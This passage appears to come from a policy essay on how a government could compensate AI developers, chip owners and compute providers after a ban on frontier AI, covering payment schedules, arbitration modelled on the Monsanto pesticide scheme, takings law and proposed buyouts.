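If other customers will pay only 40% of the price in the example firm's $30bn compute contract, the loss is $18bn, or $3.6bn a year for five years. The government could pay the cloud provider $18bn to cancel the contract, but the provider would make a large profit if demand for tool AI later pushed prices up.

Yearly payments would avoid this. If new customers were paying 60% of the old price by the second year, the government would owe $2.4bn for that year instead of $3.6bn. The government should calculate each payment from the general market price for computing, because a provider that could claim its actual losses would have little reason to look for good customers.

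The scheme should compensate only one company for each loss, since the developer and the compute provider could otherwise both claim for it. Congress split the tobacco money between quota owners and growers at fixed rates, which was crude but avoided thousands of arguments about leases. With a few large compute contracts, it would be worth examining who bears the loss under each. The scheme should also exclude contracts signed after the bill's cut-off date, or companies could agree on inflated prices at taxpayers' expense.

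An $18bn buyout is hard to justify if the firm can afford the loss. The case for a buyout is stronger if the firm's bankruptcy would bring down lenders and cloud companies that also serve hospitals or banks, though a loan might be enough to prevent that.

### How owners would make a claim

Most chip claims could be routine. The owner would submit serial numbers and proof of purchase, and an official would look up the price. The FCC took about two weeks on average to review a claim in early 2026, and it had received more than 57,000 claims by the end of May. It classified less than 0.1% of its payments as improper.

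Weights and contracts would cause more disputes because they have no list price. Those disputes could be settled the way they were under the pesticide law in *Monsanto*. That law let a company rely on a competitor's safety data if the company offered to pay for it. If the two companies couldn't agree on the amount within 90 days, either could demand binding arbitration, and a court could overturn the result only for fraud or similar misconduct. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had to go through arbitration before it could sue the government for any shortfall.

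Musser recommends similar arbitration for AI laws that make developers disclose trade secrets. He argues that it would make courts less likely to strike down a whole law or reopen the valuation. Protection against being struck down would matter little for a federal ban, because owners can already sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. But keeping the valuation closed could matter a great deal, because some owners have spent decades litigating in that court.

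Under the pesticide scheme, Monsanto's competitors paid for data they wanted to use. But nobody would be using the model after an AI ban, so the government would pay, and it shouldn't also choose the arbitrator. An owner could still go to court if the award fell below what the Constitution requires, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela* that judges, not Congress, decide what compensation is just.

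The government could pay part of the compensation before the final amount is settled. A 1931 law lets it take land immediately by depositing its own estimate of the price with a court, and the owner can usually withdraw that money while arguing for more. An AI scheme could do the same when the ban clearly takes property, for example by ordering companies to hand over chips. For payments the Constitution doesn't require, it makes more sense to demand that the owner drop its lawsuits before receiving any money.

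Officials should publish the procedure, whatever it is, before the first claim arrives. New Zealand's auditors thought the process for disputing a gun's price should have been clearer, and those disputes were over hundreds or thousands of dollars. Disputes over AI assets would probably involve far more.

### Has anyone proposed buying out AI developers?

There seems to be no detailed published plan for a government to buy out frontier developers and close their frontier work. The closest proposals from 2026 would give the public a share of the companies. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* contrasts Sanders's compulsory stock plan with a voluntary offer from Sam Altman, and places President Trump somewhere between them. All three would mainly share the industry's profits.

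Public ownership could even make a halt less likely. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned that a government might hesitate to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its own shares. If the government owned half of the example firm, banning the firm's frontier business would cost the Treasury $75bn.

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a company could close voluntarily or spend its whole budget on safety research and global coordination until the money ran out. Shareholders would bear the cost and would presumably object. A donor or government could offer to compensate them, but rivals could still hire the company's engineers and take its customers.

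The main problem with any buyout before a ban is that each developer the government closed would make the remaining ones more valuable. The last would be the most expensive, and new companies could start up in the hope of being bought. The government would have to offer about $150bn for the example firm's frontier business today. Once a ban had passed, it would be bargaining over used chips, a compute contract and a model that nobody could lawfully run.
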